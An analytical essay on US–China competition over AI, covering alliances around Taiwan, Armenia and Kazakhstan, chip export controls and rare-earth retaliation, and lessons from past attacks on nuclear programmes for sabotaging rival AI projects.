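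Chinese officials have objected to Taiwan's use of its chip industry to build ties abroad. In May 2025 Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, was promoting a "non-red supply chain", one that avoids mainland China. Xinhua's *Mainland slams DPP's push for 'non-red supply chain' in semiconductor industry* (2025) reports that a Chinese spokesman accused Lai of pursuing economic decoupling and kowtowing to the United States.

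In September 2025, Taiwan tried to prevent a loss of status by restricting exports of 47 products, including chips, to South Africa, which had downgraded Taiwan's representative office. China saw a chance to gain a customer. According to Africanews (2025), Beijing predicted that the controls would backfire and said it was ready to supply chips itself. Taiwan suspended the controls within days.

Beijing is much more alarmed by the prospect of foreign forces defending Taiwan. In November 2025 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, suggested that a conflict there could justify Japanese military action. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on November 19, 2025*, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, includes a question from Chinese state television that called such intervention unacceptable given China's "red line". The question was about Japan's armed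 forces, not chips.

Rendall and colleagues are probably right that an AI race would make a Taiwan crisis more dangerous, because both sides would have more at stake. But there is no public evidence that Beijing has acted against Taiwan to slow American AI.

### Partnerships around China

In December 2025 the US State Department launched Pax Silica, a coalition to secure the chips, minerals, energy and manufacturing that AI depends on. Its members include Japan, South Korea, India and the Philippines. A mid-2026 membership list in *哈萨克斯坦成为地区首个正式加入Pax Silica国际倡议的国家*, a report by Kazakhstan's state news agency, Kazinform, also includes Taiwan, under the name "Taiwan, China".

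The coalition became more explicit about security in November 2026, when the United States and nine partners, including Japan, South Korea, India and Singapore, signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains and infrastructure. Tseng (2026) reports in *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* that the declaration refers to "hostile actors" who might steal or acquire sensitive technology, but does not name China. China's foreign ministry replied the next day that AI was a shared asset of humanity and that countries should not form exclusive groups.

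Washington has also pressed governments to choose between its AI coalition and China's. ChinaTechNews.com's *China pushes back as US urges countries to pick sides* (2026) describes a draft letter, seen by Reuters, to the 35 signatories of an American statement on AI. According to the draft, countries that joined China's rival framework would probably be excluded from the American coalition. Chinese spokesman Lin Jian responded that each country had the right to choose its own partners. Caixin Global's *Business Brief (Aug. 20)* (2026) adds that Beijing called for respect for every nation's digital sovereignty.

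Lin also spoke warmly about South Korea the day he gave that answer. In the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on August 19, 2026*, he called the two countries neighbours and cooperation partners when a reporter asked about the Chinese foreign minister's upcoming visit there. Beijing had stopped the tour groups after THAAD, but it was now sending its foreign minister even though South Korea had joined an American technology coalition aimed largely at China.

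Beijing may have more to gain at the moment from winning countries over than from pressuring them. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in Business Standard's *As US and China form AI blocs, countries increasingly torn between them*, says that China needs to court other countries to build a coalition, while Washington already has a network of allies. Pax Silica is also non-binding and places nothing comparable to a radar near China's borders. Beijing's approach could change if members started jointly enforcing restrictions on Chinese companies.

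China still punishes South Korean firms. In October 2025, it sanctioned American subsidiaries of the shipbuilder Hanwha Ocean. When a reporter asked China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs about South Korean media reports that Seoul saw a possible link to US–China tensions over supply chains, the spokesman told the United States and the companies to respect trade rules. However, the dispute was over shipping, and there is no publicly documented case of Beijing punishing a government for joining Pax Silica.

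### Data centres in Armenia and Kazakhstan

Armenia has no border with Russia, but it hosts a Russian military base and long relied on Moscow for its defence. In August 2026 the American company Firebird opened a data centre in the Armenian town of Hrazdan, with an American diplomat present. The Next Web's *Armenia just opened the region's biggest AI factory* points out that the site exists only because Washington licensed the export of its Nvidia chips.

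Politics helped secure the licence. The Armenian Mirror-Spectator's *Nvidia Chip Transfer Approved, Major AI Project 'Confidently' Moving Forward* (2025) reports that Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan personally lobbied Donald Trump to speed up approval. He presented the chips as part of the provisional peace deal Trump had brokered between Armenia and Azerbaijan.

The first phase was worth about $500 million. bne IntelliNews' *US firm Firebird to expand AI supercomputing hub in Armenia* (2026) reports that by February 2026 Firebird had a licence for 41,000 more advanced chips for a project costing $4 billion. The target is more than 70,000 chips and 300 MW by the end of 2027, according to NVIDIA's *Firebird Launches CIS Region's Largest AI Factory in Armenia*.

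Alexei Shevtsov, deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council, complained in October that Western intelligence services could use data centres like Firebird's in Armenia against Russia, Iran and the states of the South Caucasus and Central Asia. Interfax's *В Совбезе заявили, что новый дата-центр в Армении может использоваться против России* also quotes his argument that American agencies could access everything on Firebird's servers because the company is subject to American law.

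His legal point has some basis, since American courts can order American companies to hand over data they hold abroad. Still, he offered no evidence that anyone had used the Hrazdan site for spying. He also warned that Armenians might run short of electricity, as 300 MW is nearly a quarter of the country's winter peak demand.

Shevtsov's warning about the American data centre in Armenia was at least partly a sales pitch for Russian reactors. In Vedomosti's *Совбез указал на риски от работы американского дата-центра в Армении* (2026), he argues that Armenia should not count on American or French reactors, and calls a Russian one the obvious choice because Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, is building so many abroad.

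Russia also felt it was losing Armenia before the data centre. In Report's *Захарова*, an earlier item from an Azerbaijani news agency, the Russian foreign ministry's spokeswoman accuses Washington of trying to detach Armenia from Russia completely. The relationship was already failing before the American chips arrived. Armenians resented Russia for not protecting them from Azerbaijan, and in 2024 their government froze its participation in the Russian-led military alliance.

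Russia could disrupt the site by interfering with Armenia's electricity supply. The Caspian Policy Center notes that Russia supplies the fuel for Armenia's nuclear reactor and is heavily involved in generating the country's gas-fired power, so even slight interference could affect a data centre that needs so much electricity. Such pressure would be quiet and deniable, much like closing shops over fire safety. There is no public record of Russia doing this or taking any other action against the site.

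Kazakhstan borders both Russia and China. Firebird and Nvidia are involved in a planned $10 billion complex there for 100,000 AI chips. RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* reports that Kazakhstan's AI minister signed the Pax Silica declaration in Washington in June 2026. About three weeks later, Kazakhstan became a founding member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), China's rival grouping, headquartered in Shanghai.

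At the Shanghai conference that followed, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev stood at Xi's right for the group photograph and spoke second, ahead of the UN Secretary-General. China seems to have decided that a country with American chips was still worth courting. Business Standard reports that the objection to joining both groups comes from the State Department, which says countries can't be trusted partners in Pax Silica while substantively supporting "a competing vision".

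Loss aversion may help explain Beijing's calm. Russia was the dominant outside power in Central Asia for generations, so China judges its influence there against a low starting point, and that influence has been growing. China loses little if Kazakhstan also buys from Nvidia. Moscow has more reason to feel a loss, yet Shevtsov mentioned Central Asia only as a possible victim of American spying. Neither government is publicly known to have threatened or acted against Kazakhstan's American-backed data centres.

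### Lost neighbours and a rival's own AI

Shevtsov's complaint gives some support to the claim that an AI deal can add to a government's sense of lost influence. It does not support the further claim that losing influence makes a rival's domestic AI look more threatening, because he was worried about what Americans might do with computers in Armenia and said nothing about the models that American companies train in Indiana or Texas.

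The second claim could still be true. In Walt's theory, a state looks more dangerous when its intentions seem hostile. If Washington gathered China's neighbours into a coalition that excluded it, officials in Beijing might become more convinced that the United States would use superintelligence against them. An American model would then alarm them more, even if its capabilities had not changed.

Chinese officials have not publicly made this argument, and they cite other dangers when they describe American AI as a threat. In March 2026, reports appeared that the Pentagon wanted AI tools to look for weaknesses in Chinese power grids. In the Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks* (2026), the spokeswoman Mao Ning called the United States the leading source of instability in cyberspace.

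The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026) cites a warning by Chen Yixin, a senior Chinese security official, that AI in hostile hands could threaten China's political system and critical infrastructure. The report comes closer to the argument about lost influence when it quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, which dismissed an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a "Cold War playbook" for containing China.

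Containment in the original Cold War involved alliances with the Soviet Union's neighbours, but Amodei was calling for limits on selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China itself. A Chinese reader could find that hostile even if none of China's neighbours had joined Pax Silica.

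## Economic coercion: withholding chips, minerals and markets

Most of the actions the United States and China have openly taken against each other's AI industries are restrictions on trade. Washington has withheld chips and the machines that make them. Beijing has withheld minerals and has also kept its own companies from buying American chips. Both have found that withholding also hurts the country that does it, which loses sales or gives the other a reason to stop depending on it.

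### How a chokepoint becomes leverage

Some economic networks grow so unevenly that most of the traffic passes through a few hubs. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) argues that a state can use such a hub against others if it has legal authority over the hub and its own institutions and norms let it use that authority. It can then gather information from the traffic, or cut a rival off (the "chokepoint effect"). The United States has done both with SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments. According to Lawfare, it used SWIFT data after the attacks of September 2001 to find organisations funding terrorists, and in 2012 it and Europe pressed SWIFT to cut off Iranian banks.

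Legal authority matters more than where the chips are made. American rules also cover certain foreign-made chips that depend on American technology, so Washington has a say over where Taiwan's TSMC sells its products.

A seller has little leverage if the buyer can quickly replace the part being withheld. Suppose the buyer loses 10 a year until it has another source, while the seller loses 2 a year in sales. If the buyer never comes back, the seller loses 40 over twenty years. A buyer that needs five years to replace the part loses 50, more than the seller, but one that needs only two years loses 20, half as much as the seller.

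A seller loses almost nothing by making a threat that works, but carrying out the threat gives the buyer a reason to look for other suppliers. A seller that wants a concession should therefore withhold as little as possible for as short a time as possible. If it wants to weaken the buyer instead, it has to keep withholding, even though the buyer depends on it less each year.

### Denial and coercion

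*Denial* means withholding something from a rival regardless of what the rival does. Unlike coercion, it comes with no demand, so the target can't end it by complying.

The American chip controls began mainly as a way to deny China advanced chips. In *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said that China used such chips to produce advanced weapons, make faster and more accurate military decisions, and commit human rights abuses. BIS did not say what Beijing could do to have the controls lifted. Its one demand was about inspections. If a government kept American officials from checking where chips had gone, the companies concerned could be blacklisted.

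In Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, by contrast, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman calls the latest of the controls "a typical act of economic coercion". He uses the word loosely, but the mistake is understandable, because a Chinese company that can't get chips is in the same position whatever the purpose of the rule. Washington has also suspended some of its controls in return for Chinese concessions, so it is hard to believe that they were never meant for bargaining. Beijing could find out whether a control was meant for bargaining only by offering a concession and seeing whether Washington then let the chips through.

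A target that mistakes denial for coercion may retaliate to improve its bargaining position, even though there is nothing to negotiate. If it mistakes coercion for denial, it will see no point in conceding and will invest in its own factories.

### American controls from 2022 to 2024

The rules of 7 October 2022 required licences for exporting advanced AI chips to China, for supplying Chinese supercomputers, and for equipping factories that could make advanced chips. A Chinese-owned factory making logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below could expect a refusal. Americans also needed a licence to support the work of such factories.

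Nvidia responded by designing chips for China that fell just inside the limits. These had almost the full processing power of the originals but exchanged data with one another more slowly, because BIS's limits also covered this interconnect speed. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes how BIS closed this gap a year later by replacing the interconnect speed test with one for *performance density*, roughly a chip's processing power for its size. BIS also extended licence requirements to 43 countries to catch resale.

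In December 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security announced a third round of export controls to "further impair" China's ability to make advanced chips, according to its release *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024). It blacklisted 140 more entities and restricted high-bandwidth memory, which Huawei is now short of. The next day China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in chips and weapons. Beijing cited national security, but VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) notes that observers widely saw the ban as retaliation.

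### Rare earths and the truce of 2025

China has an even stronger hold over rare earths, a group of metals that manufacturers need for powerful magnets. It produced 91% of the world's refined magnet rare earths in 2024, according to International Energy Agency figures in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). China would lose little export income by withholding these metals, because they bring in only a tiny part of it.

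In April 2025, days after President Trump announced worldwide tariffs, China began requiring a licence for every shipment of seven rare earths, again citing national security. NDTV Profit's *China, US Still To Agree On Rare Earth Deal Weeks After Talks* reports that magnet shortages threatened production in industries from carmaking to robotics, and that this in effect gave Beijing an advantage in trade talks. The report does not mention any delay to AI development.

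The next round began on 29 September, when BIS extended its blacklist to any company at least half owned by companies already on it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *BIS's 50% Affiliates Rule* (2025) quotes Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge, as saying that BIS was "closing the loopholes". Ten days later China greatly widened its rare-earth controls, with plans to review case by case any export meant for making advanced chips or for developing AI with possible military uses. This was the first Chinese mineral control aimed openly at AI. Trump responded by threatening a 100% tariff.

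Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October and agreed to a truce. China suspended the October controls for a year. It also agreed to end its investigations of American chip companies, including Nvidia, according to the White House account reported in Hindustan Times' *China to suspend some rare earth curbs, US chip firm probes* (2025). The United States reduced some tariffs and suspended the new blacklist rule. K&L Gates' *White House Announces One-Year Suspension Of BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025) explains that the suspension applied worldwide, so China also won relief for blacklisted firms' subsidiaries in other countries.

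China's coercion had limited success. It got Washington to shelve a rule that American officials had defended on national security grounds a month earlier, but the main chip controls stayed. China also kept most of its leverage. Semafor's *Trump-Xi trade deal brings rare earths reprieve* (2025) notes that China's April controls remained in place and that the new mines and refineries Washington was arranging with other countries would take years to produce anything.

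When the truce was about to run out in November 2026, the two governments extended it by only two months, to 10 January 2027. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had just urged China to carry out its promises "fully and immediately". Short extensions suit a government that wants to maintain a threat, because the other side has to keep cooperating. They also give American manufacturers a reason to find other suppliers.

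### Nexperia

Nexperia, a chipmaker based in the Netherlands, belongs to the Chinese company Wingtech, which BIS had blacklisted in December 2024. On 30 September 2025, the day after BIS extended its blacklist to subsidiaries, the Dutch government took powers to block Nexperia's major decisions. It cited serious management failures and a risk that Europe would lose essential technology, and denied acting at Washington's request. On 4 October China stopped Nexperia's Chinese factories, which package most of its chips, from exporting them.

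Nexperia makes simple parts, such as diodes and transistors, that have little to do with AI and often cost a few cents. But carmakers use them in huge numbers and must test a replacement before fitting it. Within weeks, Honda had halted production at a plant in Mexico. China agreed to let shipments resume as part of the truce with the United States, and the Dutch government suspended its order in November.

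The parts were a chokepoint only because they were slow to replace, and hardly anyone outside the car industry had noticed this. The Dutch government probably did not expect that intervening in a company in Nijmegen would stop a Honda factory in Mexico. A government that uses ownership rules to put pressure on a rival's AI industry could also struggle to predict who will be harmed.

### Chips that Beijing would not let in

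In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell China its H200, a chip then one generation behind its best. BIS set the terms in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). It would consider applications case by case instead of normally refusing them, and a seller could ship China at most half as many of the chips as it had shipped to American customers. Washington had previously tried to keep powerful chips out of China, but one stated purpose of the new policy was to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States.

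Kessler said controlled sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem", according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Nvidia had long argued that shutting American chipmakers out of China would help their Chinese competitors. On this view, selling China slightly outdated chips would keep it dependent on American suppliers and so preserve the chokepoint.

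Beijing seems to have understood the offer the same way. By May 2026 Washington had cleared about ten Chinese firms to buy the chips, but Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200 AI* (2026) reports that the firms held back after guidance from the Chinese government. Officials reportedly worried about hidden vulnerabilities, because the chips had to pass through the United States so that Washington could collect a 25% charge. They also wanted to help Chinese chipmakers.

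BIS had approved exports of 879,868 H200s and similar AMD chips by 11 May, about a quarter of what Nvidia and AMD had asked for, according to a congressional report described in Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). But in July Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

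Beijing later let some H200s in. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 by November, but about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong without permission to enter the mainland, according to sources cited in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. An H200 has about the same processing power as an H100, so the chips in Hong Kong had roughly seven times the computing power of Huawei's large site at Horinger. By then China's government, not America's, was keeping them from Chinese developers.

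### Closing the rental market

From 2023 Chinese companies could not buy the best American chips, but they could rent time on them in data centres abroad. Imports of AI chips rose sharply in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. BIS had previously advised that providing computing power was not an export.

On 16 November 2026 BIS issued a rule to stop this. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that anyone who knowingly supplies advanced chips to a data centre now needs a licence if the centre will give a Chinese-headquartered company computing power equal to more than about 750 H100s. That is a tiny fraction of what a leading developer uses. Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with some exceptions for American companies.

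BIS said the rule would stop China from getting round the existing controls.

The next day Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping H200s and related chips to China, even those with licences. It had sold $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) cites a forecast by the bank Jefferies that the rental rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said total revenue would not suffer because demand elsewhere was so strong. If she is right, Washington can withhold chips at little cost while the AI boom lasts, but the cost will rise sharply once supply catches up.

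China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures if the United States persisted. A week later it extended the suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 January 2027. Beijing evidently had other reasons to keep the truce going, or wanted to save its strongest threat for later.

### Did the controls slow Chinese AI?

Chinese developers have had less computing power than they wanted. By the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s was selling in mainland China for more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000), three times its price a year earlier. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* reports that when the rental rule came out, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that it "sets everyone back in China". He had little reason to exaggerate, since companies don't like to tell investors that they will fall behind.

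The price rise is weaker evidence than it looks because Beijing was blocking H200s during the same months, which caused some of the shortage. Still, Beijing would not have faced the same choice between American chips and self-reliance if Washington had never restricted sales.

Chinese models now compete closely with American ones despite the export controls, but this may be more because the controls leaked badly than because compute matters little. Chinese developers rented American chips abroad and may have trained on smuggled ones. A recent study described in The Indian Express found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models that suggest training on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which have never been legal to export to China.

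A developer short of chips may still have enough to train one impressive model, but too few to run it for hundreds of millions of customers or to try many research ideas at once. This would fit Beijing's reported instruction to use the scarce H200s for training and Chinese processors for running models.

The controls have very probably reduced the amount of AI computing in China and made it more expensive. Nobody knows how many months they have delayed Chinese developers, because nobody can observe what those developers would have done with unlimited chips. The 2026 rental rule should be a better test of the controls' effect. If Chinese models begin to fall behind over the next year or two, the earlier leaks will look like the main reason they had kept up.

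### Did they make China more suspicious and self-reliant?

China set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and made self-sufficiency in chips a goal of its industrial plan the following year. The United States restricted Huawei's access to American technology in 2019. The US export controls of October 2022 therefore cannot have created China's drive to make its own chips, though they could have strengthened it.

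Beijing's treatment of the H200 is the best evidence that they did. When Washington offered the chips, Beijing accepted a shortage of computing power rather than let them in, so that its own industry would have customers. Protectionism could explain some of this, but not the worry about hidden vulnerabilities and about depending on a supplier that had already cut China off once. Nvidia's decision to stop shipping in November must have made that worry look justified.

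China's drive for self-reliance in chips comes largely from the state, and Chinese companies are less committed to it. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent reportedly ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that American rules still allow, worth over $35 billion at list price. Chinese firms will keep buying American chips for as long as both governments let them.

It is harder to show that the controls made Chinese leaders believe the United States is hostile. In March 2023, five months after the first controls, Xi accused Western countries led by the United States of containing and suppressing China. But he already had other grievances, including American support for Taiwan, and Chinese officials had complained about containment before the chip controls. Expressing anger in public is also useful to a government that wants its companies to buy Chinese products.

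Some Chinese observers see the American government as less united than Jervis's hypothesis about misperception would predict. Chen Hong, a professor at East China Normal University, gave the Global Times an account close to Doshi's, saying that the rental rule had been issued hastily, under "domestic political pressure and departmental power struggles". This could reassure a reader in Beijing, because a divided government may have no settled plan to hold China back, but it could just as easily persuade him that no American promise about chips will last past the next scandal in Washington.

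## Covert sabotage and air strikes: what attacks on nuclear programmes achieved

Export controls can keep new chips from a rival but don't disable the ones it already owns, so a government that wants to stop a project already under way has to damage it. No great power is publicly known to have done this to another's AI industry. The best evidence of what an attack would achieve therefore comes from nuclear programmes, which states have attacked with air strikes, cyberattacks and planted explosives since the Second World War.

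A nuclear bomb needs either plutonium, which forms inside a reactor, or highly enriched uranium. Centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas, which concentrates the rare kind of uranium atom that splits most easily. Attackers have therefore mostly aimed at reactors and centrifuges.

### Osirak, 1981

On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor near Baghdad that Iraq had not yet started up. The raid took less than two minutes. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, later estimated that it had delayed an Iraqi bomb by up to 15 years.

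Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, doubts that Israel's air strike on the Osiraq reactor caused any substantial delay. The reactor's design made it a poor source of plutonium. The CIA thought it could produce about 1 kg a year, the Iraqis 2 kg, the French 4 kg and the Israelis 8 kg. Even the most sophisticated bomb needs about 5 kg, so Iraq would have needed about five years per bomb on the CIA's estimate and under eight months on Israel's.

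Iraq would also have had to divert the plutonium unnoticed. French technicians worked at the reactor every day, and getting enough for one bomb would have meant moving highly radioactive uranium rods in and out of the reactor's pool about 1,200 times. If France had found out, it could have stopped supplying fuel.

After the raid on the Osirak reactor, Saddam Hussein brought back a leading physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, whom he had jailed in 1979, and told him to build a bomb in secret. According to Reiter, the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so that inspectors could confirm that the reactor was in ruins while Iraqi scientists worked elsewhere. The KGB taught the Iraqis to disguise and scatter their new buildings.

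The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021) describes a classified assessment in which the US State Department's intelligence branch correctly predicted that Iraq would spend years evading inspectors, and judged that the raid may have done more harm than good.

Jeremy Tamsett makes the best argument for the raid. He points out that losing Osirak forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to enriched uranium, which was harder to make, and that Iraq still had no bomb when the Gulf War began in 1991. Reiter replies that Iraq had not yet solved several problems of bomb design that it would have faced with either material. Jafar expected the centrifuges to be ready by 1993 or 1994.

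In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer draws on new Iraqi sources and accepts part of each argument. She finds that the attack forced Iraq onto a slower technical route but also triggered a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. Reiter thinks Saddam had ordered his scientists to build a bomb as early as 1979, but both agree that the raid made him try much harder. Braut-Hegghammer finds that Iraq was on the verge of success a decade later. Saddam's invasion of Kuwait then stopped the programme by leading to a war and intrusive inspections, which Israel could not have counted on in 1981.

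### Al-Kibar, 2007

Syria secretly built a reactor at al-Kibar, in its eastern desert, with North Korean help. Israel bombed it in September 2007, before it started operating. Fuhrmann recounts in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that Syria then bulldozed the remains, apparently to stop inspectors from learning more about the site. There is no sign that Syria tried to replace the reactor.

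Al-Kibar is the clearest success among these attacks. Syria had only one such plant and depended on foreigners to build it. It also denied that the building had been a reactor, which made it awkward to call for retaliation. Israel's official silence until 2018 also helped reduce the pressure to retaliate. But Syria's civil war began less than four years after the raid, so nobody can know whether a more stable Syria would have tried to build another reactor.

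Israel had asked President George W. Bush to bomb the Syrian reactor, and he had refused. He wrote in his memoirs that the mission would have been easy but that attacking a sovereign country without warning would cause "severe blowback". Few leaders condemned Israel when it carried out the strike.

### Stuxnet, 2009–10

Stuxnet was a malicious computer program that damaged centrifuges at Natanz, then Iran's main enrichment plant, by changing how fast they spun. Meanwhile, the operators' screens showed normal readings. A Belarusian security company found the program in June 2010. Most experts believe the United States and Israel created it, though neither has officially admitted this.

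The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, estimated that Stuxnet destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, counted about 4,900 centrifuges enriching uranium in mid-2009 and about 3,800 in early 2010. But Iran's centrifuges often broke down on their own, so Stuxnet may not account for the whole drop.

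American officials told the *New York Times* in 2012 that the operation had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by 18 months to two years. Ivanka Barzashka, then a researcher at King's College London, disputed this the following year, noting that Iran's production of enriched uranium had risen during the attacks. It might have risen faster without Stuxnet, but Iran had installed thousands of centrifuges that it was not yet using, so losing 1,000 would have mattered less than it sounds. A delay of some months fits the inspectors' figures better than one of two years, and the officials who gave the longer estimate had an interest in making the operation look successful.

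Iran replaced the broken machines and built up its own hacking forces. In 2016 American prosecutors charged seven Iranians with cyberattacks on dozens of American banks between 2011 and 2013.

Sabotage at Natanz continued in April 2021, when an explosion that Iran blamed on Israel cut the plant's power and wrecked many centrifuges. Two days later Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60%, up from its previous maximum of 20%. Bombs generally use about 90%. Iran may already have wanted to enrich further, but the sabotage gave it an excuse to do so.

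### Iran, 2025–26

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites between 13 and 24 June 2025, and the United States struck three of them with aircraft and missiles on 22 June. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the attacks affected seven declared facilities that had held nuclear material, including the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow. Rauf's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* (2025) adds that satellite images showed damage to a centrifuge factory and the destruction of plants that prepared uranium for enrichment.

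The strikes did far more damage than Stuxnet, but the estimated delay was short. Middle East Eye's *US intel says war Iran has not set back Iran's nuclear programme* (2026) reports that American intelligence agencies had thought Iran could build a bomb in three to six months, and that after the strikes they raised this to between nine months and a year, a delay of about six months. The delay would matter only if Iran decided to build a bomb, and American intelligence had assessed in early 2025 that it had not decided to.

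The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026. Slattery, Landay and Banco reported in May that two months of war had not changed the estimate. The attackers had concentrated on conventional military targets, although Israel had also hit several important nuclear sites.

The IAEA can't say where Iran's highly enriched uranium is now. It estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg enriched to 60% when the bombing began, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. In February 2026 the agency told Iran that satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to the tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored some of the uranium. PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify* reports that the agency also saw activity at Natanz and Fordow but could not tell what it was for.

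The strikes also ended most inspections. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July 2025, agreed in September to procedures for letting inspectors back, and cancelled the agreement in November. Iran had declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit the next day, but the bombing started that day and the visit did not take place. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the agency as saying that it does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material.

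By November 2026 inspectors had returned only to the Bushehr power station, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. The United States was by then asking Iran to let inspectors into sites that US forces had bombed. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) describes the United States and three European governments accusing Iran of "stonewalling".

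### When the attacks worked

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, summarise their research on attacks against nuclear facilities since 1941. Their study of the consequences covers 16 attacks up to 2007, of which only the raids on Osirak and al-Kibar took place in peacetime. Those two raids caused modest delays. The wartime attacks achieved less because they often missed or the attacker did not know where to aim. In 1991 the United States bombed Iraq for weeks but left several nuclear sites untouched because it had not discovered them.

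A rival is much easier to hold back when it depends on a single source of something essential. Germany's wartime nuclear programme relied on one plant in Norway for heavy water, a reactor ingredient. Fuhrmann writes that British commandos failed to destroy the plant in 1942, and that it lost only a few months' production to Allied bombing a year later. But the Allies kept trying, and when the Germans tried to move the equipment and remaining heavy water out of Norway in 1944, saboteurs sank the ferry carrying them.

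| Attack | Did the programme depend on one site? | Could the target rebuild without foreign help? | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak | Yes | No, and France did not replace the reactor | Disputed, from almost none to 15 years |
| Al-Kibar | Yes | Probably not | No known second attempt |
| Stuxnet | Largely | Yes | Disputed, from almost none to two years |
| Iran, June 2025 | No | Largely | About six months |

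In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran would achieve little, because its facilities were scattered and possibly hidden, and its own scientists could rebuild them. That assessment has held up fairly well. They also thought an attack was less likely than the press implied, because Israel and Iran had never fought directly. The two countries fired missiles at each other in April and October 2024, so by 2025 they met one of the main conditions that Fuhrmann and Kreps associate with attacks.

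The Belfer Center policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, by Braut-Hegghammer, suggests that the target's stage of development also matters. A country that has barely started may find rebuilding too expensive. One that has mastered the technology can recover quickly, and has many officials and scientists who want it to. An early attack is therefore more likely to work, but the attacker has the least evidence of a threat at that stage.

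The prospect of retaliation may not be enough to prevent an attack. Fuhrmann and Kreps found in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* that states will accept serious consequences if they feel threatened enough by a particular country getting the bomb. But some cases Fuhrmann describes elsewhere fit this finding badly. India called off a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s partly because it expected international condemnation, and the United States held back from bombing North Korea partly because of the likely military consequences.

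None of the countries in the table had nuclear weapons, unlike the two leading AI powers. The Soviet Union seriously considered striking China's nuclear facilities in 1969, when China already had the bomb, but did not attack. In the early 1960s, before China had the bomb, President Kennedy's options for stopping its programme included tactical nuclear weapons and Taiwanese saboteurs. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) cites the American debate to argue that fear of a rival's AI could lead to sabotage, which is the basis of its proposal for MAIM. The debate is at least as good an example of restraint, because Kennedy's government was badly frightened and still decided to wait.

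### AI projects as targets

A large AI data centre is much easier to find than a secret reactor, but satellite images of a site like New Carlisle don't show what its chips are doing. In this respect, AI development is more like Iran's nuclear programme in 2026 than Syria's in 2007.

Iran's missing uranium is the closest parallel to a model's weights, because both are the valuable product of a large facility and their owner can move them before an attack. Weights are far easier to save, since a model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. A developer can keep copies in several places, and an attacker could never be sure that it had destroyed them all. An attack would therefore do little to eliminate an existing model, but it could slow the training of the next one or leave the owner with fewer chips to run the current one.

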